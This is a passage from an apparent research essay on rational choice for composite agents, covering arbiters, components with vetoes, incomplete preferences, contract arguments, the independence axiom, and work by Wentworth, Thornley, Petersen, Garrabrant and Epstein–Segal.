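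A reduced version of the model has one motor system, one cognitive system and one unit of resources. The motor task could use the whole unit, while the cognitive task's need is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each system's loss is the square of its shortfall. If the central system could see the cognitive need, it would always supply half of it. Since it can't, it caps the cognitive system's share at 1/3. The cognitive system then receives all it needs when its need is 0.3, but when its need is 0.9 it receives 1/3 instead of 0.45. Hidden needs therefore lead to flawless performance on easy tasks and worse performance on hard ones, as Alonso and colleagues find in their full model.

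The cap also depends on needs that could have arisen but didn't. If the need could be anywhere between 0 and 2, the cap would be 2/3, so the same need of 0.9 would get twice as much. A wider range of needs makes the central system give more, whereas a wider range of buyers made trade less likely in the broker's case.

This dependence on beliefs leads to inertia when the central system has to learn what needs are typical. If a task has been hard in the past, the central system expects it to be hard again and raises the cap. Alonso and colleagues show that today's allocation then increases with past needs, even if needs are drawn independently from the same distribution at each date. An observer might mistake this for habit or a lasting preference for one task.

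The brain-imaging evidence is broadly consistent with scarce resources and central coordination. Parts of the lateral prefrontal cortex are more active when people do two tasks at once than when they do them one after the other. When people do both at once, total activation is also lower than the sum for the two tasks done separately, and they are slower or make more mistakes. But such studies don't measure the model's reports or caps, and Alonso and colleagues acknowledge that researchers are still working out where the central system is and what it does.

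## Consistency of choices among sure outcomes

A composite with a self-interested arbiter can still be perfectly consistent. Suppose that every outcome is certain, the arbiter knows the components' utilities and nobody can pay anybody else. Let A be the set of outcomes that every component accepts, and suppose that A is the same in every choice problem. From any menu with at least one acceptable outcome, the composite then chooses the acceptable outcome with the highest W, the arbiter's own payoff. (We ignore ties.)

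These choices satisfy the weak axiom. Suppose the composite chose x from one menu containing y, and y from another menu containing x. It chooses only acceptable outcomes, so x and y are both in A. The arbiter could have chosen y when it chose x, so W(x) > W(y). It could also have chosen x when it chose y, so W(y) > W(x), a contradiction.

The proof allows the components' circumstances to change, as long as A stays the same. In the warehouse's first year, the bakery's outside option could have fallen from 4 to 3 without affecting any decision, because malt was worth only 2 to the bakery. The fall to 1 mattered because it added malt to A.

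A utility function that fits the choices must rank every outcome outside A below every outcome in A. The order of the unacceptable outcomes doesn't matter, since the composite never chooses them. With the first year's outside options, for example, we could assign 4 to letting, 2 to splitting, and 0 to both flour and malt. Malt is then tied for last, although it is the broker's favourite.

Ortoleva (2008), in *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion*, addresses a similar gap in a model of a person with a default option. If the person keeps the default when g and h are also available, we can't tell from that choice how they rank g against h. Ortoleva assumes that they rank the two as they would without a default. For the warehouse, this would mean using the broker's own ranking, which puts malt above flour, but no choice could confirm it while A stayed the same.

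### Dependence on the starting point

The changes that components will accept often depend on what they already have. Wentworth and Lorell imagine two people who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping. We add an arbiter that chooses among the toppings both people will accept.

| Topping | David | John | Arbiter's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | Third |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | First |
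| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | Second |

Each person's outside option is to keep the current pizza. If they start with mushroom, both accept pepperoni but John refuses anchovy, so the composite chooses pepperoni. If they start with anchovy, David refuses everything else, so the composite keeps anchovy even though pepperoni is available. The menu is the same in both cases, so the two choices together violate the weak axiom. But for any one starting point, A is fixed and the choices are consistent.

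Wentworth described this kind of composite, without the arbiter, in *Why Subagents?* (2019). A committee that must approve every change unanimously keeps whichever pizza topping it has, anchovy or pepperoni, and has no hidden preference between them. Nobody can get it to pay for a series of trades that ends where it began. The starting point may also be hard to see. In a financial market, the distribution of wealth among the traders affects what the market as a whole will hold, even at the same prices. The accumulated weights of a long-lived composite have a similar effect.

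Economists have used the same structure to model one person who is reluctant to give up what they have. Masatlioglu and Ok (2005), in *Rational choice with status quo bias*, proposed a theory that allows for this reluctance and includes ordinary rational choice as a special case. Masatlioglu and Ok (2013), in *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments*, give simpler axioms, which are equivalent to the earlier ones when the number of options is finite. A choice problem is now a menu that may or may not include a status quo. There are three axioms:

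- Choices satisfy the weak axiom across all problems with the same status quo, and across all problems without one.
- If the agent gives up x for y when only those two are available, it chooses only y from the pair when there is no status quo. If it chooses y from a larger menu when x is the status quo, it chooses only y from that menu when y is the status quo.
- Suppose that the status quo x is never the agent's only choice from any part of the menu that includes x and something else. Suppose also that, without a status quo, the agent would choose some option on the menu over x. Then it chooses from the menu as though there were no status quo.

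An agent satisfies these axioms exactly when there are criteria u₁, …, uₖ that explain its choices in the following way. With status quo x, it chooses the y that maximizes

u₁(y) + … + uₖ(y), subject to uᵢ(y) ≥ uᵢ(x) for every i.

Without a status quo, it maximizes the same sum over the whole menu. The constraints look just like the components' vetoes, but a self-interested arbiter maximizes W, not the sum of the components' utilities.

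The theorem also covers this arbiter if the arbiter's preference decides the choice when there is no status quo. We can use the components' utilities uᵢ as criteria and add one more, MW − Σuᵢ, where M is a large number. The criteria then sum to MW, which ranks outcomes as the arbiter does. If M is large enough, the extra criterion is higher for y than for x exactly when the arbiter prefers y. The composite therefore leaves x only for something that the arbiter prefers and no component vetoes. So the criteria can add up this way even if the arbiter doesn't care about the components. In the pizza example, the plain sum of David's and John's utilities happens to give the arbiter's ranking, with pepperoni at 5, anchovy at 4 and mushroom at 3.

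Some evidence from individuals supports the axioms. Masatlioglu and Ok cite a 1989 experiment by Knetsch in which about half the participants chose the first of two goods when they owned neither, but about 90 percent kept it when they already owned it. In a later experiment, 75 to 85 percent of participants satisfied the third axiom, depending on the treatment. The constraint is psychological in a person, but in a composite it comes from the components' right to refuse.

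Components may also tolerate small losses, perhaps because refusing a deal has drawbacks for them. If David would accept a loss of 1, he would give up anchovy for pepperoni, and the composite would choose pepperoni from every starting point.

But tolerance can also cause inconsistency. Suppose a component values three outcomes at 3, 2 and 1 and will accept a loss of 1, while the arbiter ranks them in the opposite order. If the component starts with the outcome worth 3, the composite moves to the one worth 2. If it starts with the outcome worth 2, the composite moves to the one worth 1. This violates the second axiom but not a weaker version that Masatlioglu and Ok also study, which compares only pairs of options. By making one offer after another, the arbiter can lead a short-sighted component to an outcome it would have refused at the start.

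Even then, the composite never goes in a circle, because the arbiter prefers each new outcome to the last.

### Dependence on the menu

The outside option may also depend on what else is on the menu. Suppose a component's contract guarantees it at least half of the best utility it could get from the menu. The component values x at 4, y at 6 and z at 10, while the arbiter prefers x to y and y to z.

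| Menu | Component's minimum | Acceptable | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y | 3 | x, y | x |
| x, y, z | 5 | y, z | y |
| y, z | 5 | y, z | y |
| x, z | 5 | z | z |

Adding z to the menu of x and y changes the composite's choice from x to y. The composite doesn't choose z, but having z available entitles the component to more than x provides. These choices violate the weak axiom even though there is no initial endowment, so they also violate the first of Masatlioglu and Ok's axioms.

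The composite's choices between pairs are worse, because it chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x. An outsider who controlled the menu could exploit this. If the composite had z, they could charge the arbiter a small fee to swap it for y, and another to swap y for x. They could then offer z again, and the component would insist on it. An arbiter that saw this coming might refuse to pay, but preferring x to y and y to z would not be enough to protect it.

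An observer who knew the component's utilities and its guarantee could work out A for each menu and predict every choice.

### The contract argument

In 2019, Wentworth saw nothing wrong with a committee that keeps whatever it has. In 2023, after Nate Soares persuaded him otherwise, he and Lorell argued in five steps that such a committee would have a reason to change.

1. The composite prefers one option to another, but has no preference between either of them and a third. The pizza example has this *strong incompleteness*, since the composite prefers pepperoni to mushroom but won't trade either for anchovy or anchovy for either. No utility function fits, because anchovy would need the same number as both.
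2. Before any offers arrive, the components can sign a binding contract. They agree about how likely the various offers are.
3. Some contract benefits them all. John gives up his veto on replacing mushroom with anchovy, and David gives up his veto on replacing anchovy with pepperoni. On average, they end up with less mushroom and more pepperoni.
4. As long as any strong incompleteness remains, the components can gain from a further contract. If they take every such gain, none remains.
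5. Preferences without strong incompleteness fit a utility function. Options between which the composite has no preference form groups, and the composite ranks the groups.

As a numerical example of the third step, suppose that half the time the pair have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and the other half they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. If both keep their vetoes, David's expected utility is 2 and John's is 1.5. If both give up their vetoes, David's is 2.5 and John's is 2.

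If the second kind of offer is three times as common as the first, David loses by giving up his veto completely, because his expected utility falls from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to decide at random, when the contract is signed, whether he gives it up. If the probability that he does is one-third, the average amount of anchovy stays the same and each person gains 0.25.

One commenter objected that this composite would still miss some gains. If the two offers came one after the other, it would complete the move from mushroom to pepperoni only a third of the time. Wentworth replied that the contract needn't be the best one. The argument requires only that some contract improve on the original arrangement.

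The fifth step allows more than it seems to, because Wentworth and Lorell count two options as equally good even if the composite refuses to swap them in either direction. A composite could therefore rank anchovy and pepperoni equally, and both above mushroom, yet still keep whichever of the two it started with. Another commenter gave the example of two people, only one of whom can live. Neither would trade their own life for the other's, and calling the pair indifferent seems to miss this.

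The second step is also difficult. Contracts can be expensive, and commenters pointed out that private information may prevent even beneficial deals, as Myerson and Satterthwaite showed for trade. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that different beliefs about future offers could rule out their contract, though these differences could also make bets possible.

### Avoiding bad outcomes without a complete ranking

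Elliott Thornley, who hopes to use gaps in preferences to design AI systems that let people shut them down, replied to Wentworth and Lorell that the trouble arises because their composite is short-sighted. It refuses to swap mushroom for anchovy because it doesn't consider that it could later swap anchovy for pepperoni.

Thornley's alternative, the Caprice Rule, lets an agent choose arbitrarily between options when it has no preference, but forbids it to follow a plan that leads to a worse outcome than another available plan would. An agent that expects both swaps will therefore take the anchovy. It may then keep the anchovy or swap it for pepperoni, since it still has no preference between them, but it won't end up with mushroom. An agent that doesn't expect the second swap will miss the chance to get pepperoni, but it won't know that, so it has no reason to change its preferences.

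Wentworth answered that an agent may think ahead without knowing which offers it will get. Thornley replied that such an agent can treat taking the anchovy as a lottery. If it has a 50 percent chance of later swapping the anchovy for pepperoni, it compares this lottery with mushroom. It may have no preference between them, and then neither choice is a mistake by its own standards.

Thornley accepted a narrower version of the argument, in which a far-sighted designer sets the preferences of a short-sighted agent. Even in that version, filling a gap in the agent's preferences reduces the chance of a bad outcome only if some sequences of offers are more likely than others.

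Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proves a formal version of the reply. Under Petersen's rule, an agent may pick any currently acceptable plan that wasn't strictly worse, at an earlier stage, than another currently acceptable plan. An agent that follows the rule never carries out a plan when it could have had a better one, even under uncertainty, and never has to choose against its preferences.

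The remaining worry is that the agent will come to behave as though its preferences were complete. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule walks towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water. If unforeseen options appear, earlier choices can restrict later ones. Petersen proves a limit to this restriction when options divide into groups and the agent can rank options within each group but not across groups. The agent can always choose arbitrarily among at least as many options as there are groups.

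Wentworth objected that this only moves the completion of the agent's preferences to the start, because once the agent has picked a plan, it acts as though it had a complete ranking. That is a fair description of a single plan, but the weak axiom compares choices across decision problems. A mule offered hay and water on both days could choose hay today and water tomorrow, and no strict ranking would fit both choices.

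A composite needs more than foresight, because John will accept anchovy as a step towards pepperoni only if he can be sure that David will then give up the anchovy, which David would rather keep. The arbiter can solve this by offering the two swaps as a package, which raises David's utility from 1 to 2 and John's from 2 to 3. David has to make a binding promise, but it covers only this sequence, so the pair still keep anchovy if they start with it. The composite can therefore avoid ending up with mushroom without completing its preferences.

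The broader contract is different because David and John sign it before they know which pizza they will start with. Once David has anchovy, none of these toppings can compensate him for giving it up.

### When the arbiter picks the contract

An arbiter that chooses the contract will pick the acceptable one that pays it most. David and John both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, and three complete rankings are consistent with that: David's (anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom), John's (pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy), and a compromise (pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom). The table shows what some contracts would achieve if the two kinds of offer were equally common. Any coin toss happens when David and John sign the contract.

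| Contract | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | David | John |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Compromise ranking | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Toss: compromise or David's | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 2.75 | 1.5 |
| Toss: compromise or John's | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 | 2.25 |

David and John would accept any of these contracts. If an anchovy supplier pays the arbiter a commission, the arbiter proposes a toss between the compromise and David's ranking, which leaves John no better off than without a contract. An arbiter that wanted as little anchovy as possible would propose a toss between the compromise and John's ranking, leaving David no better off. Whichever way the coin lands, the composite then has a complete ranking and satisfies the weak axiom from every starting point. But that ranking depends on the arbiter's commission as well as on what David and John want.

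It also depends on their outside options. If John could get 1.75 elsewhere, the arbiter working for the anchovy supplier would have to use the compromise ranking with probability three-quarters instead of one-half. Two composites with the same components and the same arbiter could therefore end up with different rankings if their components signed at different times, when their outside options were different.

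Side payments would remove the need for a coin toss. If the utilities were sums of money, the arbiter could charge David and John a total of 1 for the compromise, which is all they gain from it. It could charge David 1 for his own ranking but would have to pay John 0.5. If the supplier paid the arbiter more than 1 for each anchovy pizza, the arbiter would earn more from David's ranking than from the compromise.

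The arbiter may also prefer that David and John sign nothing. If its commission came from mushroom pizzas, every contract in the table would cost it money, and without side payments it would have no reason to arrange one. The composite's preferences would then stay incomplete, even though David and John could both gain from a contract. Wentworth and Lorell's argument therefore works only if the arbiter profits from the contract or a rival can offer it instead.

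Contracts may be even less likely to remove an inconsistency that comes from the menu. In the earlier example, suppose the menu of x and y and the menu of all three options are equally likely, so the composite chooses x half the time and y half the time. The component could give up its guarantee in return for a coin toss at signing that decides whether the composite always chooses x or always chooses y. This would make the choices consistent, but both parties would have the same chances of x and y as before, so neither would have a reason to sign.

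## Consistency of choices among lotteries

In the warehouse's first year, the broker could earn more from a lottery between malt and letting than from any use it could choose outright. The bakery accepted the lottery because it made its decision before the draw and considered only the average payoff. A more cautious bakery might insist on getting at least its outside option whichever use was drawn. Whether the composite satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms depends on which of these conditions its components require before they consent.

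One component is enough to show the difference. Suppose its outside option is worth 5, the arbiter gets nothing if it leaves, and there are three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Arbiter | Component |
|---|---|---|
| p | 4 | 6 |
| q | 10 | 2 |
| r | 0 | 10 |

### Consent in every outcome

Suppose the component accepts a lottery only if every possible outcome is worth at least 5 to it. It then accepts p, r and any lottery between them, but refuses any lottery with a chance of q. From the lotteries the component accepts, the arbiter picks the one with the highest expected payoff for itself. Over p and r, the composite is therefore an expected-utility maximizer with the arbiter's own utility function, which assigns 4 to p and 0 to r. The same is true with many components if we keep only the outcomes that all of them accept.

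The function can't be extended to cover q. The composite ranks p above r, and r above q, so continuity requires it to rank some gamble between p and q above r. But the component accepts r and refuses every such gamble, however small the chance of q. No utility for q is low enough to rank r above all of these gambles. It would have to be below −396 for a gamble with a 1 percent chance of q, and below −3,996 for a 0.1 percent chance, and the limit keeps falling as the chance shrinks.

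The other three axioms can still hold. We can rank lotteries by their probability of an unacceptable outcome, lowest first, and break ties by the arbiter's expected payoff. This ranking is complete and transitive, satisfies independence, and fits all the composite's choices.

Continuity is also the axiom with the weakest standard defence. A money pump is a series of trades, each of which an agent is willing to make, that leaves it with what it started with but less money. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) finds compelling money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only a near money pump for continuity.

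### Consent on average

Now suppose that the component accepts any lottery from which it expects at least 5. If the choice is between p and q, the component still refuses q, so the composite chooses p. But suppose that the composite instead chooses between two mixtures before a coin toss. Heads gives r in both mixtures, while tails gives p in one and q in the other.

| Mixture | Arbiter | Component |
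|---|---|---|
| Half p, half r | 2 | 8 |
| Half q, half r | 5 | 6 |

The component accepts both mixtures, so the arbiter takes the one with q. This violates independence, because mixing both options with r reverses the composite's preference for p over q.

The reversal happens because r gives the component 5 more than its outside option, which more than makes up for its shortfall of 3 under q. The value of q to the composite therefore depends on what else the lottery contains.

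The composite still has a consistent ranking of lotteries. The set of lotteries that the component accepts is the same for every menu, so the earlier proof for sure outcomes carries over, and the choices satisfy the weak axiom. What the ranking lacks is the expected-value form. The forum post *On The Independence Axiom* calls the other three axioms relatively uncontroversial and credits independence with most of the structural work in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. (Continuity can also fail here, but only at the boundary. If a lottery gives the component exactly 5, adding any chance of q makes it unacceptable.)

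### A preference for randomizing

Now suppose the arbiter can choose p, q, r or any lottery over them. If it picks q with probability y and r otherwise, the component expects 10 − 8y, so y can be at most 5/8. At y = 5/8, the arbiter expects 6.25. Including p in the lottery would lower this.

Unlike an expected-utility maximizer, this composite strictly prefers a lottery to each of its possible results. The composite's best acceptable sure outcome, p, yields 4 for the arbiter, so the arbiter would give up as much as 2.25 to use a randomizing device that the component trusts.

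The multiplier on the component's constraint is 1.25, because q and r tie at that weight: 10 + 2 × 1.25 = 0 + 10 × 1.25 = 12.5. At this weight, p scores 11.5. If r is not available, the arbiter's best lottery is p with probability 3/4 and q with probability 1/4, which gives it 5.5. Now p and q have to tie, so the multiplier is 1.5.

Each choice maximizes the expected value of some function, W + 1.25u for the first menu and W + 1.5u for the second, where u is the component's utility. Neither function fits both choices. With a weight of 1.25, the composite would choose q for certain from the second menu, which contains only p and q. With a weight of 1.5, r scores 15 and the others 13, so the composite would choose r for certain from the first menu. The first choice requires q and r to have equal values, and the second requires the same of p and q, so the only function that fits both gives all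 three outcomes the same value and is therefore consistent with any choice.

### After the draw

The lottery between q and r has a five-in-eight chance of ending in q, which gives the component 2. The component would then rather leave and take 5. If it can leave after the draw, the arbiter gets nothing from either q or r, so the arbiter does best to choose p. The arbiter then needs the component's consent in every outcome, rather than only on average. This restores the expected-utility form on p and r and lowers the arbiter's expected payoff by 2.25.

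The component gains from the right to leave, since p gives it 6 and the arbiter's favourite lottery gives it only 5. But both parties would do better with a lottery that has a 49 percent chance of q and a 51 percent chance of r, which is worth 4.9 to the arbiter and 6.08 to the component, compared with 4 and 6 from p. When the component has the right to leave, the composite satisfies independence on the outcomes it can choose, but it forgoes a lottery that both parties would have preferred at the start.

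To get that lottery, the component has to make its promise binding. It could post a deposit that it loses if it leaves. A deposit worth 3 would be enough, because leaving would then be worth 5 − 3 = 2, the same as staying with q.

The arbiter also has to commit to the result of the draw. If the draw produces r, the arbiter gets nothing, and it could switch to p without causing the component to leave. It could also declare the draw void and hold another. If it did this whenever r came up, it would always end with q, and a component that expected this would never accept the lottery.

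### The dynamic argument for independence

The standard defence of independence uses this gap between what an agent prefers before a draw and what it prefers afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the general problem that a series of choices can serve someone's concerns badly even though each choice seems to serve them well on its own. In *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, Gustafsson says the standard defence argues that anyone who violates independence would have to act against their own preference in some sequence of choices. He adds that different versions of the axiom need different assumptions and don't all support expected utility theory equally well.

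We can build such a sequence for the composite, starting with the mixture of p and r. Before the coin toss, an outsider offers to replace p with q for a small fee. The arbiter gains 3 on average from the change, so it pays. If the coin lands tails, the component threatens to leave. The arbiter would lose everything if it left, so it pays a second fee to get p back. If the coin lands heads, the arbiter receives r. In both cases the arbiter ends up with the outcome it would have had without trading, but it has paid two fees after tails and one after heads.

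An arbiter that foresaw the threat would refuse the first swap. It would lose no fees, but it would keep the mixture worth 2 even though it preferred the one worth 5. So foresight protects the composite from the money pump but does not give it the plan it ranked highest.

*Resolute choice* is a different reply. A resolute agent adopts the best plan at the start and carries it out, even if it would choose differently were it facing the later decision afresh. Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in a 1990 book on dynamic choice. The chapter *Connections* presents it as a pragmatically defensible solution for agents whose preferences don't fit expected utility theory. A resolute composite would keep q after tails and wouldn't pay the second fee. Gustafsson has a chapter arguing against this reply.

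When the agent is a single person, the dispute is partly about whether it makes sense to follow a plan that the person no longer prefers. In a composite, the component's ranking of outcomes never changes. It always preferred p to q, and accepted a chance of q only because it also got a chance of r. Whether the composite can be resolute therefore depends on enforcement. With a large enough deposit, the composite carries out its plan and no outsider can exploit it in this way. Without one, an arbiter with foresight won't offer q, and the violation disappears. The money pump works only if the arbiter mistakenly believes that the deal is binding.

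### Diamond's objection and the second toss

The best-known objection to independence for groups is about fairness. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond criticized Harsanyi's theorem with a case in which a government must give one indivisible good to one of two people with equal claims to it. If the two outcomes are equally valuable, independence implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving the good to the first person, but many people think the toss is better because it gives both a fair chance.

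Harsanyi replied in 1975 that the accidents of birth and life history already amount to a lottery, and asked why a bureaucratic lottery should be any fairer. A related objection is that the argument for tossing the coin still applies after the toss. If the first person wins, the government still faces two people and one good, so it should toss again, and it would never hand the good over.

Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, answer that the second toss seems necessary only if the government forgets the first. After the first toss, both people have had their chance and no longer have equal claims. Epstein and Segal reject *consequentialism*, the rule that an agent should rank its remaining options as though the earlier stages had never happened. They require that the later ranking agree with the original plan. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected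 Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, had argued for the same requirement for individuals, but Epstein and Segal think the case is much stronger for societies.

They illustrate it with two people who share one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health is worth 10 to whoever gets it, and zero, one and two units of money are worth 0, 2 and 3 respectively. Society maximizes the product of the two people's expected utilities. Its best plan is to toss a coin for health and give each person one unit of money, which gives each an expected utility of 7 and makes the product 49.

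Suppose person 1 wins the toss. Keeping to the plan gives utilities of 12 and 2, whose product is 24. Giving all the money to person 2 gives 10 and 3, whose product is 30, so a society that ignored the past would break its plan. Epstein and Segal's society also counts what each person would have had if the coin had landed the other way, which is 2 for person 1 and 12 for person 2. It compares (12 + 2) × (2 + 12) = 196 with (10 + 2) × (3 + 12) = 180, and keeps to the plan. As with components that can leave, the weights on each person's utility depend on the past.

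A self-interested arbiter may use a lottery without caring about fairness. Suppose it has one indivisible good to give to component A or component B. The good is worth 1 to each, and each has an outside option worth 0.4. If the arbiter gives the good to A outright, B leaves. An arbiter that favours A will therefore give A the good with probability 0.6, the most that B will accept. In Epstein and Segal's theory, when society is indifferent between two outcomes about which its members disagree, a 50-50 lottery is the unique best mixture of them. The arbiter instead chooses the lottery most favourable to A that both components will accept, and would give A the good outright if B's outside option fell to zero.

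The violation can have the same structure in both cases, though. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2010) considers someone who weakly prefers an outcome of 8 for themselves and 5 for another person to one of 7 each. If a coin toss will decide between one of these outcomes and one that gives them 1,000 and the other person nothing, they prefer the 7 each. This reverses their preference, just as adding r reversed the composite's preference between p and q. Fudenberg and Levine show that even very weak forms of this concern for fair chances are inconsistent with independence.

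Fair chances also differ from fair results. Many people might prefer a fair coin toss in which both parties get 1 or both get 0 to one in which exactly one of them gets 1. Preferences that depend only on each party's expected utility must rank the two tosses equally, because each party expects ½ in both. The composite with average consent has preferences of this kind, so it may produce very unequal results even when every party's expected utility looks reasonable.

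### Garrabrant's couple

Scott Garrabrant uses the same idea to argue that rational agents needn't satisfy independence. In what he calls *geometric rationality*, an agent with several sets of interests maximizes the geometric average of their expected utilities. If there are two sets with equal weight, the agent maximizes the product of their expected utilities.

His example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob, more strongly, prefers Boston. Bob also has an 80 percent chance of a job in California, which would be much better for him and about as good as Boston for her. Garrabrant gives no utilities, but these would fit:

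| City | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Boston | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| California | 3 | 10 | 30 |

If California is unavailable, the couple choose Boston. But if they have to plan before Bob hears about the job, "California, or else Atlanta" gives Alice 3.6 and Bob 8.4, with a product of 30.24, while "California, or else Boston" gives them 3 and 9, with a product of 27. They therefore choose Atlanta as their fallback, which violates independence.

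Suppose Bob doesn't get the job and somebody offers to let the couple move to Boston for a penny. Garrabrant says they should refuse, because Bob had a large chance of getting what he wanted and Atlanta was Alice's part of the bargain. Garrabrant also thinks the couple should choose Atlanta even if they had never discussed a fallback, because they would have agreed on it if they had. This second claim is much harder to extend to a self-interested arbiter and its components. A deposit can enforce a contract they signed, but a component that would now do better by leaving has no incentive to honour a contract they only would have signed.

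One commenter proposed including the job offer in the description of the outcomes. "Atlanta after losing the job" could then have a higher utility than "Boston after losing the job", while plain Boston still had a higher utility than plain Atlanta. This restores the expected-utility form but, like treating every date as a new kind of outcome, it wouldn't help an observer predict the next choice.

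Another objection was that Bob could insure Alice by paying her if they moved to Boston, which might leave both better off than the fairness plan would. Garrabrant agreed that a couple who can transfer utility at a fixed rate should maximize the sum of their utilities. He chose a decision as large as where to live because full compensation for it might be impossible.

### The case for one weighted sum

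A more general reply, which Ngo encountered, is that merging parties would do better to maximize a single weighted sum. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about what an AI acting for humanity should want, supports this by arguing that an AI whose utility function has an extra term for equality may make a choice that everybody opposes. For example, it might give two people 4 each instead of tossing a coin to give one of them 10 and the other nothing, even though each would expect 5 from the toss.

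That argument works against a concern for equal results, but not against the rules proposed by Garrabrant and by Epstein and Segal. Those rules use expected utilities, so they never choose a lottery when another available one is better for everyone. A problem can arise when the parties apply such a rule separately to each of several decisions.

The p, q and r composite has this problem. Suppose that half the time it can choose among lotteries over all three outcomes, and half the time only among lotteries over p and q. If the component must expect at least 5 in each case, the multipliers are 1.25 and 1.5. Giving the component one more unit of utility in the first case lowers the arbiter's payoff by 1.25, and giving it one less in the second raises the arbiter's payoff by 1.5. A single deal covering both cases can therefore raise the arbiter's expected payoff without lowering the component's.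 The table gives the arbiter's payoff first and the component's second.

| Deal | All three available | Only p and q available | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 5/8 q, 3/8 r: (6.25, 5) | 3/4 p, 1/4 q: (5.5, 5) | (5.875, 5) |
| Joint | 1/4 q, 3/4 r: (2.5, 8) | q: (10, 2) | (6.25, 5) |

The joint deal is better for the arbiter and no worse for the component, and the arbiter could share its gain so that both benefit. A single function, W + 1.25u, now fits both choices. As in the reply to Ngo, the parties can do all the randomizing on the day they sign. With probability 1/4, they create an agent that gives the component a weight of 1.2 and always chooses q. With probability 3/4, they create one that gives it a weight of 1.3 and chooses r when r is available and q otherwise. The expected payoffs are again 6.25 and 5, and whichever agent they create satisfies independence from then on.

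This is a strong argument for a weighted sum when the parties can foresee their decisions and bind themselves. Different multipliers in different problems are a sign that both parties could gain from a wider contract. The argument is weaker against Garrabrant's couple, at least with the utilities above. Moving from Boston to Atlanta raises Alice's utility by 3 and lowers Bob's by 3 whether or not California was ever possible, so no trade between the two situations would benefit them both. With equal weights, the two cities have the same sum, so either choice is consistent with it.

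A wider contract also requires more commitment. Under the joint deal, the component gets 2 for certain whenever r is unavailable, even though it could leave and get 5. The weights also still depend on circumstances. If all three outcomes were available less than three-eighths of the time, the component's weight would be 1.5 instead of 1.25.

### Hidden decisions

Someone who maximizes expected utility may also appear to violate independence if an observer overlooks one of their decisions. Suppose a student will attend one of two schools and must buy a house near one of them. She values either school at 10 if she lives near it and at 4 if she doesn't. If she knows which school she will attend, she buys the house near it and gets 10. If a coin toss will decide the school after she buys, her expected utility is 7. An observer who sees only schools and lotteries over schools would conclude that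 she prefers either school for certain to a coin toss between them, which no expected-utility function over schools allows.

Economists call these *induced preferences*, because the hidden decision produces them. Kreps and Porteus (1979), in *Temporal von Neumann–Morgenstern and Induced Preferences*, used a hidden decision to interpret preferences about when uncertainty is resolved. Machina (1984), in *Temporal risk and the nature of induced preferences*, studied a related and slightly more general class. Ergin and Sarver (2015), in *Hidden actions and preferences for timing of resolution of uncertainty*, present a model that includes both as special cases, and use a student's choice of house as one of their examples.

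In the simplest version, the value of a lottery is

max over a of E[U(x, a)],

where x is the outcome that the observer sees and a is the hidden decision. For any fixed a, this value is linear in the probabilities. The maximum of several linear functions curves upwards, so a mixture is never worth more than the average of the lotteries in it. The student may dislike randomizing, but she can't strictly prefer it.

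The composite has the opposite attitude. We can write the value it assigns to a lottery as

min over λ ≥ 0 of {E[W] + λ(E[u] − 5)}.

If the component expects at least 5, the minimum is at λ = 0 and the value is the arbiter's expected payoff. If it expects less, the expression falls without limit as λ grows, which represents refusal. A minimum of linear functions is concave, so a mixture can be better than every lottery in it.

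The composite's hidden decision is the component's choice to stay or leave. Once we include that choice in the outcomes, the arbiter is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer. If it offers q alone, it loses the component and gets nothing. The student chooses her house to suit herself, so she can only gain from learning the result of the toss before she buys, whereas the component decides to suit itself rather than the arbiter, so the arbiter wants the draw to come after the component has committed. An observer who saw only p, q and r would misread both, taking the student to be averse to randomizing and the composite to be drawn to it.

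The component may have hidden decisions of its own to make before a lottery is resolved. Epstein and Segal note that even individuals generally violate the expected-utility axioms when they face such decisions, and give the example of a military draft lottery, before which people still have to plan their lives. Suppose that waiting for the draw between q and r disrupts the component's plans and lowers its utility by k. The arbiter must then raise the component's expected utility from the outcomes to 5 + k, which lowers the arbiter's own payoff to 6.25 − 1.25k. Once k exceeds 1.8, the arbiter does better with p, and the composite stops randomizing even though the component could still bind itself to accept the result.

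## Inferring the arbiter's aims from the composite's behaviour

An arbiter that gives a component a share only to stop it leaving can make the same choice as one that cares about the component. In the earlier example of sharing one unit, the arbiter gave each of two components 0.25 and kept 0.5. A selfish arbiter does this if both outside options are 0.5, and so does an arbiter that needs nobody's consent but gives each component's utility the same weight as its own payoff. The two explanations are *observationally equivalent* here, meaning that they predict the same behaviour. Repeated observations of the same division can't distinguish them, so an observer would need to see what the arbiter does when circumstances change.

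### Three tests

An observer could change a component's outside option, the arbiter's own stake in the decision, or the arbiter's beliefs about the components' types. The table shows what A receives after the first two kinds of change. It includes an arbiter that cares about the components and also needs their consent.

| Change | Selfish | Caring, needs no consent | Caring, needs consent |
|---|---|---|---|
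| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A's outside option rises to 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| A's outside option falls to 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| An outsider takes a fifth of what the arbiter keeps | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

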